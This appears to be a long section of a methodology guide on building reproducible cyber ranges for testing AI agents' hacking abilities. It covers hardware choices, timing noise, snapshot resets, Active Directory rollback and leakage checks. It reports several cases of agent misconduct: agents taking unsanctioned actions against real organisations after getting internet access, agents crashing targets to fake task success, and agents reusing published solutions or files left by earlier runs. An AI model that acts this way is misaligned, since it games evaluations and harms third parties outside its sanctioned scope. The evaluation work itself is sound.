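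An evaluator can also mix the two, with virtual machines for the Windows domain and containers for Linux web services. Proxmox supports this directly. *Comparison of Proxmox and OpenNebula as Cyber Range platforms* (Simpalingabo, 2024) describes how Proxmox manages virtual machines and Linux containers through one interface, and NetApp notes that both can connect to the same virtual networks. The drawback is that the team has to maintain two kinds of image, reset hosts in two ways, and make sure both halves return to their starting state together.

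### Choosing by type of target

| Target | Suggested choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linux web application or database | Container | Starts quickly and loses little fidelity |
| Linux decoy with a few open services | Container | Cheap enough to have dozens |
| Windows domain controller, member server or workstation | Virtual machine | Containers can't join a domain |
| Linux server with a planted kernel flaw | Virtual machine or microVM | Needs its own kernel version |
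| Host with a commercial endpoint security product | Virtual machine | The product may need kernel drivers |
| Host on which access must survive a reboot | Virtual machine | Needs a real boot process |
| FreeBSD or other non-Linux system | Virtual machine | Needs a different kernel |
| Industrial controller | Container for its control logic, real device for flaws in its built-in software | A container copies the behaviour but not the manufacturer's code |

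The last row draws on *ICS-SimLab* (2025), which uses containers to simulate industrial controllers, sensors and operator screens. An agent in such a range can learn to interfere with a simulated process but can't find flaws in a real controller.

A host that fits two rows should be built to meet the more demanding one. For example, a Linux web server with a planted kernel flaw needs its own kernel, even though its web application would run well in a container.

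### A 20-host range, run 40 times

The accountancy firm from the previous section has 18 Windows hosts and two Linux servers. The Windows hosts have to be virtual machines because they belong to a domain and run antivirus software. That leaves only the two Linux servers to decide on.

Suppose each Windows host gets 4 GB of memory, which was DetectionLab's average and is Microsoft's minimum for Windows 11. A Linux virtual machine gets 2 GB, as in Nakata and Otsuka's experiment, and a Linux container gets 0.5 GB. The agent's attack machine gets 4 GB. Using only virtual machines, a build with 18 Windows hosts and two Linux servers needs 18 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 4 = 80 GB. Using containers for the Linux servers reduces this to 77 GB.

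The evaluator has one server with 256 GB of memory and keeps 16 GB for the hypervisor, which leaves 240 GB for the range. Each run lasts up to 24 hours, and the evaluator allows an hour between batches to restore and check the machines. For comparison, the table includes a technology firm with the opposite mix of hosts.

| | Memory per build | Builds at once | Batches for 40 runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
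| Accountancy firm, all virtual machines | 80 GB | 3 | 14 | 350 hours (about 15 days) |
| Accountancy firm, mixed | 77 GB | 3 | 14 | 350 hours (about 15 days) |
| Technology firm (2 Windows, 18 Linux), all virtual machines | 48 GB | 5 | 8 | 200 hours (about 8 days) |
| Technology firm, mixed | 21 GB | 11 | 4 | 100 hours (about 4 days) |

The accountancy firm's range should use virtual machines throughout. Mixing in containers would save 3 GB per build, which isn't enough to fit a fourth build, so the team would be maintaining a second kind of image for no benefit. For the technology firm, mixing halves the total time and is probably worth the extra work, as long as none of its Linux hosts needs its own kernel or a real boot process.

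Startup time hardly matters in either case. At DTap's 30 seconds per machine, restoring all 63 machines in a batch one after another would take about 32 minutes. Eliminating that delay would save the evaluator only about seven hours in two weeks. Startup time matters more when runs are short. GPT-5.5's attempts on the AgentCyberRange networks took 85 minutes on average, and restoring 21 virtual machines before each attempt would add about 12% to that time.

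The estimates are more sensitive to memory. If the Windows hosts need 6 GB each, an accountancy build grows to 116 GB, only two fit on the server, and the 40 runs take about three weeks. The evaluator should measure one build's memory use under load before setting the schedule. Three builds running together may be short of processor time or disk speed even when there is enough memory, so it is also worth checking that they don't slow each other down.

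## Controlling timing and other chance variation in the network

Two builds deployed from the same images can still behave differently. Their services may start in a different order, a backup may run at a different point in the attack, or one build may respond slowly because another is using much of the server they share. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes similar variation in AI agent benchmarks, where web pages, online services and login sessions change between runs. It argues that redesigning test environments is more practical than building agents that tolerate any amount of variation. Range builders can only partly follow this advice, because the company networks they copy also vary.

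### Startup, addresses and directory updates

Machines that boot together compete for disk and processor time, so they may become ready in a different order on each run. If a web application starts before its database, it may show an error page for the rest of the run, and the agent may give up on it. A fixed wait of five minutes is too short when the server is unusually slow. A readiness check is more reliable because it uses each service as an employee would, for example by loading the login page, logging on to the domain and opening a shared file, and starts the agent only once everything works. This takes away almost no realism, since an intruder normally arrives at a network that has been running for months. The check's logons can leave credentials in memory, though, so it needs an account that would be useless to an attacker.

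Many networks assign addresses automatically through a service called DHCP, which leases each address for a limited time. If the file server is at address 14 in one build and 137 in the next, an agent that scans the addresses in order will find it sooner in the first build. Evaluators can reserve an address for each machine, as many companies do for their servers. Computers also store the addresses they look up by name, and a computer that looks up a name before the network is ready may keep a wrong answer for minutes. Clearing these caches after the readiness check fixes this.

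Active Directory can add much longer delays. Domain controllers copy changes to one another, usually within a minute at the same site but by default only every three hours between sites. If an agent adds its account to an administrators' group on one controller, the new rights may work on one server and fail on the next, depending on which controller each server uses. Windows computers also refresh their group policies, which are centrally managed settings, every 90 minutes plus a random delay of up to 30 minutes. If the agent changes a policy so that every workstation runs its program, a given workstation may run it almost at once or two hours later, which can decide the result of a one-hour test.

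Forcing all the updates just before the agent starts gives every build the same starting state with little loss of realism. Removing the random delay is less realistic, because all the workstations may then refresh at the same moment.

### Scheduled jobs and unreliable exploits

In the earlier three-host example, starting every run at the same minute of the backup job's cycle removes one source of variation, but the score then applies only to an intruder who arrives at that minute. It is usually better to choose several starting points in advance and test every model from each.

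Some exploits are unreliable because operating systems load programs at random memory addresses to stop attackers from predicting where anything is. Suppose an exploit has to guess one of 256 equally likely positions, and the service restarts at a new random position after each wrong guess. At one guess per second, the exploit takes a little over four minutes on average, but about one run in 20 takes more than 13 minutes. If the time limit is between those two times, two agents that do exactly the same thing may get different scores.

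Switching off address randomisation would make the results repeatable, but it would also remove a real defence. Evaluators can do this by accident if every build starts from a snapshot that includes memory. The vulnerable service then begins at the same address each time, so an exploit written for one fixed address will always work or always fail. Restarting the service before each run brings the randomness back, though some Windows components require restarting the whole machine.

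Server load also affects exploits and scans. A port scanner gives up on a port that doesn't respond in time, so a delay can hide an open service. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that timeouts and failed page loads can change the outcome for web-browsing agents, whatever the agent decides. Reserving processor cores and memory for each virtual machine reduces these effects, but it allows fewer builds per server and makes the range more responsive than many real office networks.

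### Simulated users and AI defenders

Programs that imitate employees usually choose their next action and its timing at random. Starting the random number generator from the same number, called a seed, lets them repeat the same choices in every run. But if all the simulated employees share one generator, a small change can alter what everyone does. For example, if the agent locks one employee's account, that employee stops drawing numbers, and the others receive different ones from then on. Giving each employee a separate generator limits the changes to the employees the agent has affected. Fixing the seed makes testing less realistic only if the evaluator uses the same one for every test, since the agent might do well with that pattern of activity and badly with others.

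Seeds help much less when the defender runs on a language model. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defending model chooses between responses such as blocking traffic, stopping programs, changing passwords and isolating machines. On a 30-host network, one defender blocked all traffic to a web server before adding the exceptions it needed, so it locked itself out and took the server offline. The attacker would have faced a quite different network if the defender had added the exceptions first. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, doesn't fully solve this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' scores varied between runs even at temperature 0. An evaluator who wants an AI defender therefore has to record its exact model and instructions, and accept that its behavior will still vary.

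### The clock keeps running while the model thinks

Login sessions, Kerberos tickets and one-time codes expire in real time, so they can run out while an AI agent is generating its next command. Scripted attacks mostly avoid this problem.

Suppose the backup program's credentials stay available for 180 seconds, and an agent that notices them as soon as they appear needs six more commands to steal them. Each command takes five seconds to run. If the model takes 20 seconds to choose each command, the theft takes 150 seconds and succeeds. If the same model chooses the same commands on a busy afternoon but takes 30 seconds for each, the theft needs 210 seconds and fails because the credentials disappear first.

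Overall time limits have a similar effect. *RangeFactory* (2026), which is about building ranges at scale, allows each agent 300 turns or one hour. An agent that averages more than 12 seconds a turn runs out of time before it uses all its turns, and at 20 seconds a turn it gets only 180. Human operators can also add delays. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent sometimes stopped during long sessions until an operator told it to continue. With an AI defender, the result may also depend on how fast the defender works. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 took between 4 and 15 minutes to finish its first round of hardening, so a weakness might or might not still be open when the attacker reached it.

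Tests outside security show how large the effect of response time can be. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models play six types of computer game. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and a smaller decision model called Jev took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Most steps in a network attack are far less urgent than a jump in a video game, so the effect should usually be smaller in a cyber range. But it could still change which of two models ranks higher if the network has short-lived credentials or a quick defender.

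Slow thinking is a real weakness in an attacker, so a test of practical threat should count the time a model spends thinking but not delays caused by a busy provider.

### Virtual clocks

*ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta about simulated environments for agents, describes two timing modes. The default mode stops the environment's clock while the model responds, then moves it forward by the time the response took, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. The second mode advances the clock by one second for every action, however long the model took. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0% in the first mode and 34.4% in the second, while Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.2% to 26.7%. Meta's researchers also tried running commercial models in real time, but left out those results as irreproducible, largely because of the providers' rate limits.

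The default mode still allows some variation, because an overloaded provider may take longer to produce the same response. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead measures time in tokens, the fragments of text a model generates. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) does the same, and reports that token counts correlate closely with real time. Counting tokens makes the hardware irrelevant, but it also hides a real advantage of models that generate tokens faster.

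Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, went further in controlling the environment. Their 33 tasks test whether agents can use items such as temporary download links and login tokens before they expire and without altering them. In one task, three links last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes eight. An agent can get all three files if it starts with the shortest-lived link, but that link will expire if left until last. These times run on a virtual clock, so delays in the model service don't count towards them. One seed fixes every random element of a task, including token contents and small timing variations. Each run also records a trace hash, a short code computed from its trace, so that it is easy to check whether two traces are identical. Wang and colleagues also fixed the model versions and set the temperature to 0.

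Even so, the results were not fully repeatable. Of 733 pairs of a model and a task, 86.6% gave the same result in every run. Eight timing-sensitive tasks accounted for most of the disagreement, including one in which login tokens change while the service limits how often the agent can request new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the agents' own choices under time pressure. That is plausible, but every run also had a real-time limit of 600 seconds, so a slow service could still have caused some failures. The 86.6% figure may also overstate repeatability, because failing every time counts as agreement, and all 14 models with published task-by-task results failed the same four tasks in every run.

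Wang and colleagues say that their clock gives up realism for reproducibility, because it leaves out network delays and variable online services. A range would lose more realism this way. ContractBench only has to control the clock of a small web server, whereas a range has to pause 20 operating systems together and stop their clocks from jumping to the real time when they resume. The evaluator also has to decide whether to pause the attack machine. Pausing it stops any password-cracking program that the agent left running, while leaving it on gives the agent cracking time that the paused clock doesn't count. In either case, connections to the real internet may time out during a long pause.

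A simpler compromise is to give every response the same amount of range time, say 20 seconds. If the model takes less time, the harness holds the command until the 20 seconds are up. If it takes longer, the range pauses at 20 seconds until the command arrives. The theft in the earlier example would always take 150 seconds. This works for comparing how well two models choose commands, but it can't show whether either would be too slow in practice.

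### Time dilation and deterministic replay

An emulator can also slow time instead of stopping it. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) changed the Xen hypervisor so that a virtual machine's clock ran slower than real time. Their software divided the clock readings by a chosen factor and delivered the machine's regular timer signals less often. With a factor of 10, ten real seconds became one second inside the machine, so data arriving at one gigabit per second seemed to arrive at ten. They did this to test software on networks faster than any they could buy.

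In a range, dilation would make the model seem faster, because the model runs outside the slowed machines. With a factor of 10, responses of 20 and 30 seconds would take two and three seconds of range time, and the busy afternoon would no longer make the theft fail. But one day in the range would take ten real days. The agent would also respond ten times faster relative to the simulated employees and any rule-based defender inside the range, so the test could badly overstate the threat.

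Dilation is hard to apply evenly. At a dilation factor of 10, a network delay of 10 milliseconds looks like one millisecond from inside the virtual machine, so Gupta and colleagues had to lengthen the real delays to compensate. They did not correct for disks also appearing faster, and they could not slow the hypervisor's handling of packets. The prototype also needed changes to the Linux kernel inside each virtual machine. *NEAT* (Lee, Sichitiu and Thuente, 2017) later made the technique more flexible by varying the factor during an experiment and supporting machines that run different operating systems.

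Deterministic replay repeats one run exactly. The hypervisor records every outside input to a virtual machine, such as packets and timer signals, and exactly when each arrived. Feeding the recording back makes the machine do the same things again. This helps explain why an exploit crashed a server, but it can't serve as the test itself, because a new agent will soon send a command that isn't in the recording. Replay can also be slow. QEMU, for example, supports it only when emulating the processor in software, without KVM's hardware support.

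### How memory and processor limits change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much computing resources alone can affect a score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in containers, under six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks each time. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources.

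Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate barely changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, the test became easier because agents could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each task a certain amount of resources and setting a separate, higher limit, close enough to the guaranteed amount that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

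The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On another coding test, SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model service slowed down at busy times, but it did not measure the change. Spreading each model's runs over the same mix of hours and days would keep the time of day from favouring one model.

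Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Its maintainers now require new runs whenever the resources change. Anthropic's threefold figure may not apply to ranges, which run different software and often use virtual machines. The attack machine's resources are probably the first to check, since extra processor cores let an agent crack more passwords in the same time.

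### Flagging runs in which the emulation fell behind

Lee (2015) warns that emulation results are compromised when the physical servers run out of resources. This may not be apparent from an agent's transcript, because a connection can time out whether a server is overloaded or well defended.

Evaluators can put a small program on each virtual machine that records the time every second, and compare its records with the physical server's clock. They can also log how long each machine waited for a processor, how many packets the virtual network dropped and whether scheduled jobs started late. They can set thresholds for these measurements by deliberately slowing the servers and seeing when the scripted solver starts to fail. This monitoring barely reduces realism if the agent can't access it.

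Evaluators need to set the rule for flagged runs before anyone sees the scores. *RangeFactory* repeats runs that the infrastructure interrupted, but counts refusals, early stops and used-up budgets as failures. Without such a rule, lost runs can distort a result badly. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 on a 15-machine network ended early because of dropped connections or frozen tools, and the results table gives the best of the ten.

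Excluding too many runs can also distort the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and ten of the failed runs ran out of memory but would have failed anyway. Excluding those ten would raise the success rate from 30% to 33%. Evaluators should therefore exclude a run only if the agent's actions didn't cause the overload.

### Whether to allow internet access

Real attackers look up flaws and download tools, so cutting an agent off from the internet may understate what it could do. But online content can change even when the evaluator keeps the range itself fixed. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed the container images for version 2.0 to make results reproducible, but still found that changes in outside software or services affected nine of its 89 tasks.

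The internet may also contain the answers. One agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers invalidated the run because the agent had found published solutions, and they accepted only 14 flags. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on a coding benchmark came from retrieving the existing fix. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's history. Because Cursor made both changes together, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the internet restriction.

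Containment is the third consideration. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* discloses that agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It now requires a justification each time it allows such access and is adding finer network controls to its ranges.

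| Access | Realism | Repeatability | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | High | Low, because pages and software change | Weak |
| Approved sites only | Fairly high if the list is broad | Moderate, because approved sites also change | Better, but agents can misuse sites that accept posts or uploads |
| Recorded copies | Moderate, with no answer to unexpected requests | High | Strong if the range has no outside connection |
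| None | Low, unless the attack machine already has the necessary tools | High | Strong |

Recorded copies are usually the best choice for comparing models. The evaluator can store software packages, manuals and descriptions of known flaws on a local server, and leave out published solutions to the range. Pilot runs will show what else agents commonly request. If the aim is to estimate what an attacker could do today, giving agents access to a list of approved sites may be worth the loss of repeatability, provided the sites are read-only and the evaluator tests all the models within a few days of each other.

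## Resetting every machine between runs

By the end of a run, an agent may have added an account, changed a password, switched off the antivirus and left its tools on five machines. If any of these changes remain, the next agent takes a different test. Evaluators usually undo them by restoring snapshots. This works well for a single machine, but it can cause faults in a network whose machines store records about one another.

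### How snapshots and clones work

A virtual machine's disk is usually a large file on the physical server. After a snapshot, the hypervisor stops changing that file and writes later changes to a second file, called an overlay. To read data, it looks in the overlay first and then in the original. Engineers call this technique copy-on-write. To revert the machine, the hypervisor deletes the overlay and starts an empty one, which takes about as long for a large disk as for a small one.

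A linked clone is a new virtual machine with its own overlay on a base disk shared with other clones. A full clone has a complete copy of the disk. Suppose the accountancy firm's 20 hosts and the attack machine each have 30 GB of data. Full clones of all 21 machines would take up 630 GB, and copying them at 500 MB per second would take 21 minutes. Linked clones take up almost no space at first. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac desktops, starts each task on a fresh overlay, and the machine is ready within 30 seconds. However, altering the base disk can damage every clone that depends on it.

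A machine restored from a snapshot that includes memory resumes with its programs running and its users logged on, while one restored from a disk-only snapshot has to boot and has nobody logged on. This matters for Windows ranges because intruders often steal credentials from memory. Memory is easy to leave out by accident, since Ansible's *community.proxmox.proxmox_snap module*, which scripts Proxmox snapshots, excludes it by default.

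### Revert, clone or rebuild

Evaluators can revert the existing machines, delete them and create fresh clones, or rebuild everything from the recipe.

| Reset | Speed | Fidelity | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert to snapshots | Usually seconds or minutes | Keeps all the history in the snapshot | Leftovers outside the snapshot survive |
| Fresh linked clones | Usually seconds or minutes | Same disks, but possibly new hardware identifiers | Duplicate or mismatched identifiers |
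| Rebuild from the recipe | Often hours for a Windows domain | New passwords and certificates, but only the history that the recipe creates | Builds differ if an installation fails or a package changes |

Cloning removes more leftover state than reverting because it also replaces the virtual hardware. But a clone may get a new network card address, in which case the IP address reserved for the old card no longer applies. The FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* describes the opposite problem, in which two clones on one network have the same network settings. If each build has its own isolated virtual network, every build can keep the same addresses without conflict.

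A sensible compromise is to rebuild once for each version of the range, test the result thoroughly, and clone it for every run. The evaluator can rebuild it a second time to check the recipe. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for office-style agents, rebuilds each task's environment twice and compares files, calendars and email.

### Why 20 good snapshots can make a broken network

Proxmox takes snapshots one machine at a time. Suppose it saves a company's database at noon and, 20 seconds later, the web server that uses it. In between, an employee submits an invoice, the database stores it as record 501, and the web server receives a confirmation. After a reset, the web server has a confirmation for a record that isn't in the database. The network was never in that state, even though each snapshot is accurate by itself.

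A set of snapshots is a consistent cut if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A message can be recorded as sent but not received, because it was still in transit, and most network software will send it again. When the cut is inconsistent, open connections break because the two ends have different records of how much data has passed between them, and copies of a database or directory can remain permanently different.

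The easiest way to get a consistent cut is to shut down every machine before taking any snapshots. No messages are then in transit, and the order of the snapshots doesn't matter. But all the machines have to boot for each run, and the simulated employees have to log on again.

To capture memory too, an evaluator can pause all the machines, take the snapshots, and resume the machines only after every snapshot is complete. This gives a consistent cut even if the machines pause a fraction of a second apart, because a paused machine can't send anything. A few packets may get lost, but ordinary connections recover from that.

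### Emulab's transparent checkpoints

Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the University of Utah extended Emulab, a public network testbed, so that it could save a running network without affecting the software on it (*Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab*, 2009).

The team synchronised the machines' clocks to within about 0.2 milliseconds and scheduled every machine's stop in advance, because an order to stop immediately would have reached them at different moments. A modified Linux kernel froze the programs and the clock together, so time appeared continuous to the software. Emulab creates network delays with special machines that hold packets back, and the team saved those packets too. Once the last machine had finished saving, all the machines resumed together.

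The team took a checkpoint every five seconds and measured what programs inside the network could notice:

| Test | Normal behaviour | Around a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Short sleep, repeated every 20 ms | 97% within 0.028 ms | Up to 0.08 ms off |
| Calculation lasting about 237 ms | 90% within 9 ms | Up to 27 ms off |
| Gap between packets at 1 gigabit per second | 0.018 ms on average | 0.33 to 5.8 ms |

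The longer gaps did not cause any packets to be sent again. In a file-sharing test with four machines, download speeds dipped slightly at each checkpoint but stayed about the same overall. Copying disk data in the background had a larger effect. A program that wrote heavily to disk took 19% longer to run while its machine was still fetching its saved disk.

These results show that a small network can be saved with almost no detectable disturbance. But the test machines had only 256 MB of memory each and ran a modified Linux kernel, and range builders can't modify Windows in the same way. They also seldom need this much precision. They take a range's starting snapshot before the agent arrives, so a delay of a few milliseconds does no harm as long as the cut is consistent.

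### Old clocks and expired credentials

A machine restored from a memory snapshot resumes with its clock set to the time of the snapshot. The domain still works if every clock is equally far behind. If only some machines correct their clocks, Kerberos authentication can fail, because it allows a difference of only five minutes. A workstation that takes today's date from the hypervisor, for example, may be three weeks ahead of the domain controller. The readiness check should therefore compare all the clocks before it tries to log on.

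Correcting every clock brings out other faults, because some credentials are now too old:

- Kerberos tickets last ten hours by default. If the planted path relies on stealing an administrator's ticket from memory, a three-week-old snapshot no longer contains a usable one.
- User passwords in a Windows domain expire after 42 days by default, so a password planted in a spreadsheet can stop working normally even though nobody has changed it.
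- Certificates for internal websites and remote access expire too, which can close a planted path or fill the agent's screen with errors.
- Computers whose domain passwords are more than 30 days old start changing them while the agent is at work, even if the evaluator has restored the whole domain together and the passwords still match.

Evaluators can switch off automatic computer password changes, exempt planted accounts from expiry, and have a simulated administrator log on after every reset. Alternatively, they can keep the whole range at its original date. This works best without internet access, since a website certificate issued after that date would appear not yet valid.

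### Domain controllers that go back in time

A domain controller numbers its changes so that other controllers can copy only the ones they lack. Suppose DC1 has reached number 100 when the evaluator takes a snapshot. During the run, DC1 makes 100 more changes, and DC2 copies them and records that it has everything from DC1 up to 200. If the evaluator then reverts only DC1, DC1 numbers its next changes from 101 again, and DC2 skips them because it has already recorded those numbers as received.

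This is called USN rollback, after the update sequence numbers. According to Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)*, monitoring tools report no errors, because DC2's records look complete. New accounts and passwords never reach DC2. An agent could steal a valid password and find that it works on some servers but not others.

Windows Server 2012 introduced a safeguard for domain controllers restored from snapshots. A supporting hypervisor gives each virtual machine an identifier that changes when someone restores a snapshot. When a controller detects the change, it starts labelling its updates as coming from a new source, so its partners accept them. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* explains that the restored controller, DC1, then copies back from its partner, DC2, whatever it lost in the revert. The safeguard helps companies but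 can spoil a test, because an administrator account created by the agent would reappear soon after the reset.

Reverting both controllers keeps the account from coming back, but the safeguard then causes another fault. Each controller tries to fetch a fresh copy of SYSVOL, the shared folder that holds group policies and logon scripts, from a partner with an authoritative copy. No such partner exists, so SYSVOL replication halts, as Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration* warns. Microsoft's *Authoritative Restore of SYSVOL after Deallocation of Azure DCs* describes small test labs where switching off rented machines to save money set off the safeguard, and provides a script that makes one controller's copy authoritative. The repair has to finish before the agent starts, because controllers stop answering logon requests until SYSVOL is shared again, according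 to CISA's *Restore SYSVOL Content in AD Domains*.

Nobel (2025), in *The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 4*, suggests a simpler method for isolated labs. The evaluator shuts down all the machines, takes snapshots of them together, and disables the Windows driver that reads the identifier. This is safe if the evaluator always reverts every controller, because none keeps a record of later changes. But reverting one alone by mistake would bring back the silent fault. Overwriting a controller's disk file with an old copy carries the same risk, because it doesn't change the identifier.

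In a range with a single domain controller, a restore can't leave it out of sync with another controller, but it's worth checking that SYSVOL is still available afterward. File servers that replicate folders to each other need more care because, according to Microsoft's *DFSR no longer replicates files after restoring a virtualized server's snapshot*, they have no equivalent protection against rollback.

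### Random numbers that repeat

A memory snapshot also saves the state of the programs that generate random numbers. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that this can break encryption. They loaded a web browser, took a snapshot, and restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. Firefox sent both sites the same secret value in all three trials, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. Either site could have decrypted the traffic to the other.

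They also restored an Apache web server five times and compared every pair of restores. On the VirtualBox hypervisor, all ten pairs reused the same random values for digital signatures, which is enough for an attacker to work out the server's private key. Apache mixes the time into its random numbers, so clock synchronisation should have prevented this, but the server often began answering requests before its clock had been corrected. On VMware, zero to six of the ten pairs matched, depending on the conditions.

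Those programs are old, and Linux has improved since. Chalios noted in *#snapsafe* (2022) that the Linux kernel now refreshes its own random number generator after a machine is cloned, but that other generators and supposedly unique identifiers stay the same.

In a range, repeated random numbers could create a weakness that the real company doesn't have, particularly if several workstations are clones of one memory snapshot. They could also let a login token from one run work in the next. Disk-only snapshots avoid most of these problems because every program starts from scratch, although keys and identifiers stored on disk still repeat. With memory snapshots, evaluators can follow the advice in AWS's *Working with snapshots* and generate secrets and identifiers after each machine starts.

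### What a snapshot misses

Resetting the targets does nothing about information stored elsewhere.

| Place | What can survive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack machine | Tools, notes and cracked passwords | Replace it for every run |
| Shared storage | Files the agent uploaded or changed | Give each run its own copy |
| Name server outside the range | A record that points a company name at the agent's machine | Move the name server into the range |
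| Log collector | Alerts that lead the defender to block the agent at once | Start each run with an empty log |
| Physical server's network tables | Old addresses and connections that a firewall still lets through | Create a new virtual network and clear the tables |
| Agent's saved memory | A description of the route from an earlier run | Start with empty memory |

Resets can easily miss some state. The password-cracking program hashcat keeps a file of every password it has cracked, so if the attack machine isn't replaced, the next agent may need only seconds to recover a password that took the last one three hours. Linux can keep tracking an idle connection for up to five days by default. Ansible can temporarily detach a container's mounted folders when it takes a snapshot, which leaves their contents out.

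Leakage of this kind has already affected real tests. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a report from AISI that one agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used.

Leftovers can also make a test harder, so an evaluator can't assume that leakage only raises scores. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents tasks that an earlier agent had wrongly submitted as complete. The agents didn't know that the earlier attempt had failed. Their success rates were between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from a clean state, largely because they accepted the existing work instead of checking it. The researchers chose failed attempts that looked finished, so ordinary leftovers would probably lower success rates less.

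The order of the cleanup matters as well. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed commands in pairs of runs, where the first run asked a shared service to make a change after a short delay. Whenever the change arrived after the second run had begun, it altered that run's result. Waiting for the change to finish, then restoring the service and checking its value, removed the problem in all 200 pairs. In a range, evaluators should likewise stop the attack machine and any unfinished jobs before restoring the targets.

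### How to test for leakage

A leakage test compares a reset machine with a clean reference. To make the reference, the evaluator starts two builds that no agent has touched and hashes every file on both. Some files, such as logs, will differ between the two builds, and the evaluator can list these as expected differences. Any other difference found after a run and a reset needs an explanation.

File hashes don't cover everything, so the evaluator should also compare:

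- accounts, group memberships and computer records in the directory
- open ports, running services and scheduled jobs
- name server records and firewall rules
- the date and time on every machine.

Planting markers is a more direct test. A script writes a different random string in every place the agent could reach, including each disk, the directory, the shared storage, the log collector and the agent's own notes. The evaluator first confirms that a search finds all the strings, then resets the range and searches again. Any string that remains shows where the reset failed. The scoring program should also run before each agent starts, and the score should be zero.

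The evaluator can run the scripted solver on the first build and again after the reset that follows the last run. If the solver succeeds the first time but fails the second, the reset has probably broken something. Success the second time is weaker evidence that the reset worked, because the solver follows its usual route and does not test for shortcuts that earlier agents left behind. The evaluator can look for these with a second script that skips a necessary step, such as stealing the workstation password, and so should always fail.

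Leakage can also appear as an order effect. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, the first run changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, but in none when the order was swapped. The fault was deliberate, so these figures don't measure how common such faults are, but the same swap works in a range. One script can alter the machines, and another can check whether anything has changed. Real agents are much less sensitive detectors of leakage. If they succeed in 6 of 20 runs on new builds and 9 of 20 on reset ones, the difference could easily be chance.

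The quick checks should run after every reset, and the full marker test whenever someone changes the reset procedure. If a check fails, the next run shouldn't start. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents, has a strict mode that stops when it can't set up a clean environment. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that evaluators who find a leak only after the runs are over group the connected runs instead of counting each one separately, because ten successes on one leaking build may mean that one agent found the route and nine others reused what it left behind.

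## Dealing with targets that the agent breaks

A reset repairs the range between runs, but an agent can also break a target during a run. The evaluator then has to decide whether the damage is part of the test and whether the run still counts. These decisions can change the score a great deal, so they are best made before testing begins.

### How agents cause damage

Exploits sometimes crash the service they attack. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) tested an agent on a Windows network with three domains. It gives the example of EternalBlue, a well-known exploit that can crash a Windows machine instead of taking it over. The crash ends that attack and blocks any later route through the same machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), some correct exploits failed because the target was already unresponsive or degraded, probably after an earlier agent's attempt.

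CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that some agents deliberately crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw named in the task. This produced a successful score in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on known flaws.

At the accountancy firm, ten wrong password guesses lock an account, which also blocks any employee or scheduled job that uses it. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* told its agent not to guess passwords online because guessing can lock accounts, which is also why real attackers avoid it. The paper argues that turning lockout off would make a test less realistic.

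Changing credentials can do wider damage. An agent with the right permissions may reset someone's password to log in as that person, which breaks any service that relies on the old password. The Zerologon exploit blanks the domain controller's computer password in the directory but not the copy stored locally on the controller, and the mismatch can break replication and other parts of the domain. Deleting accounts is risky too. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* had to drop a defensive action that removed compromised accounts, because the attacker mostly took over the root account and removing root broke the machine.

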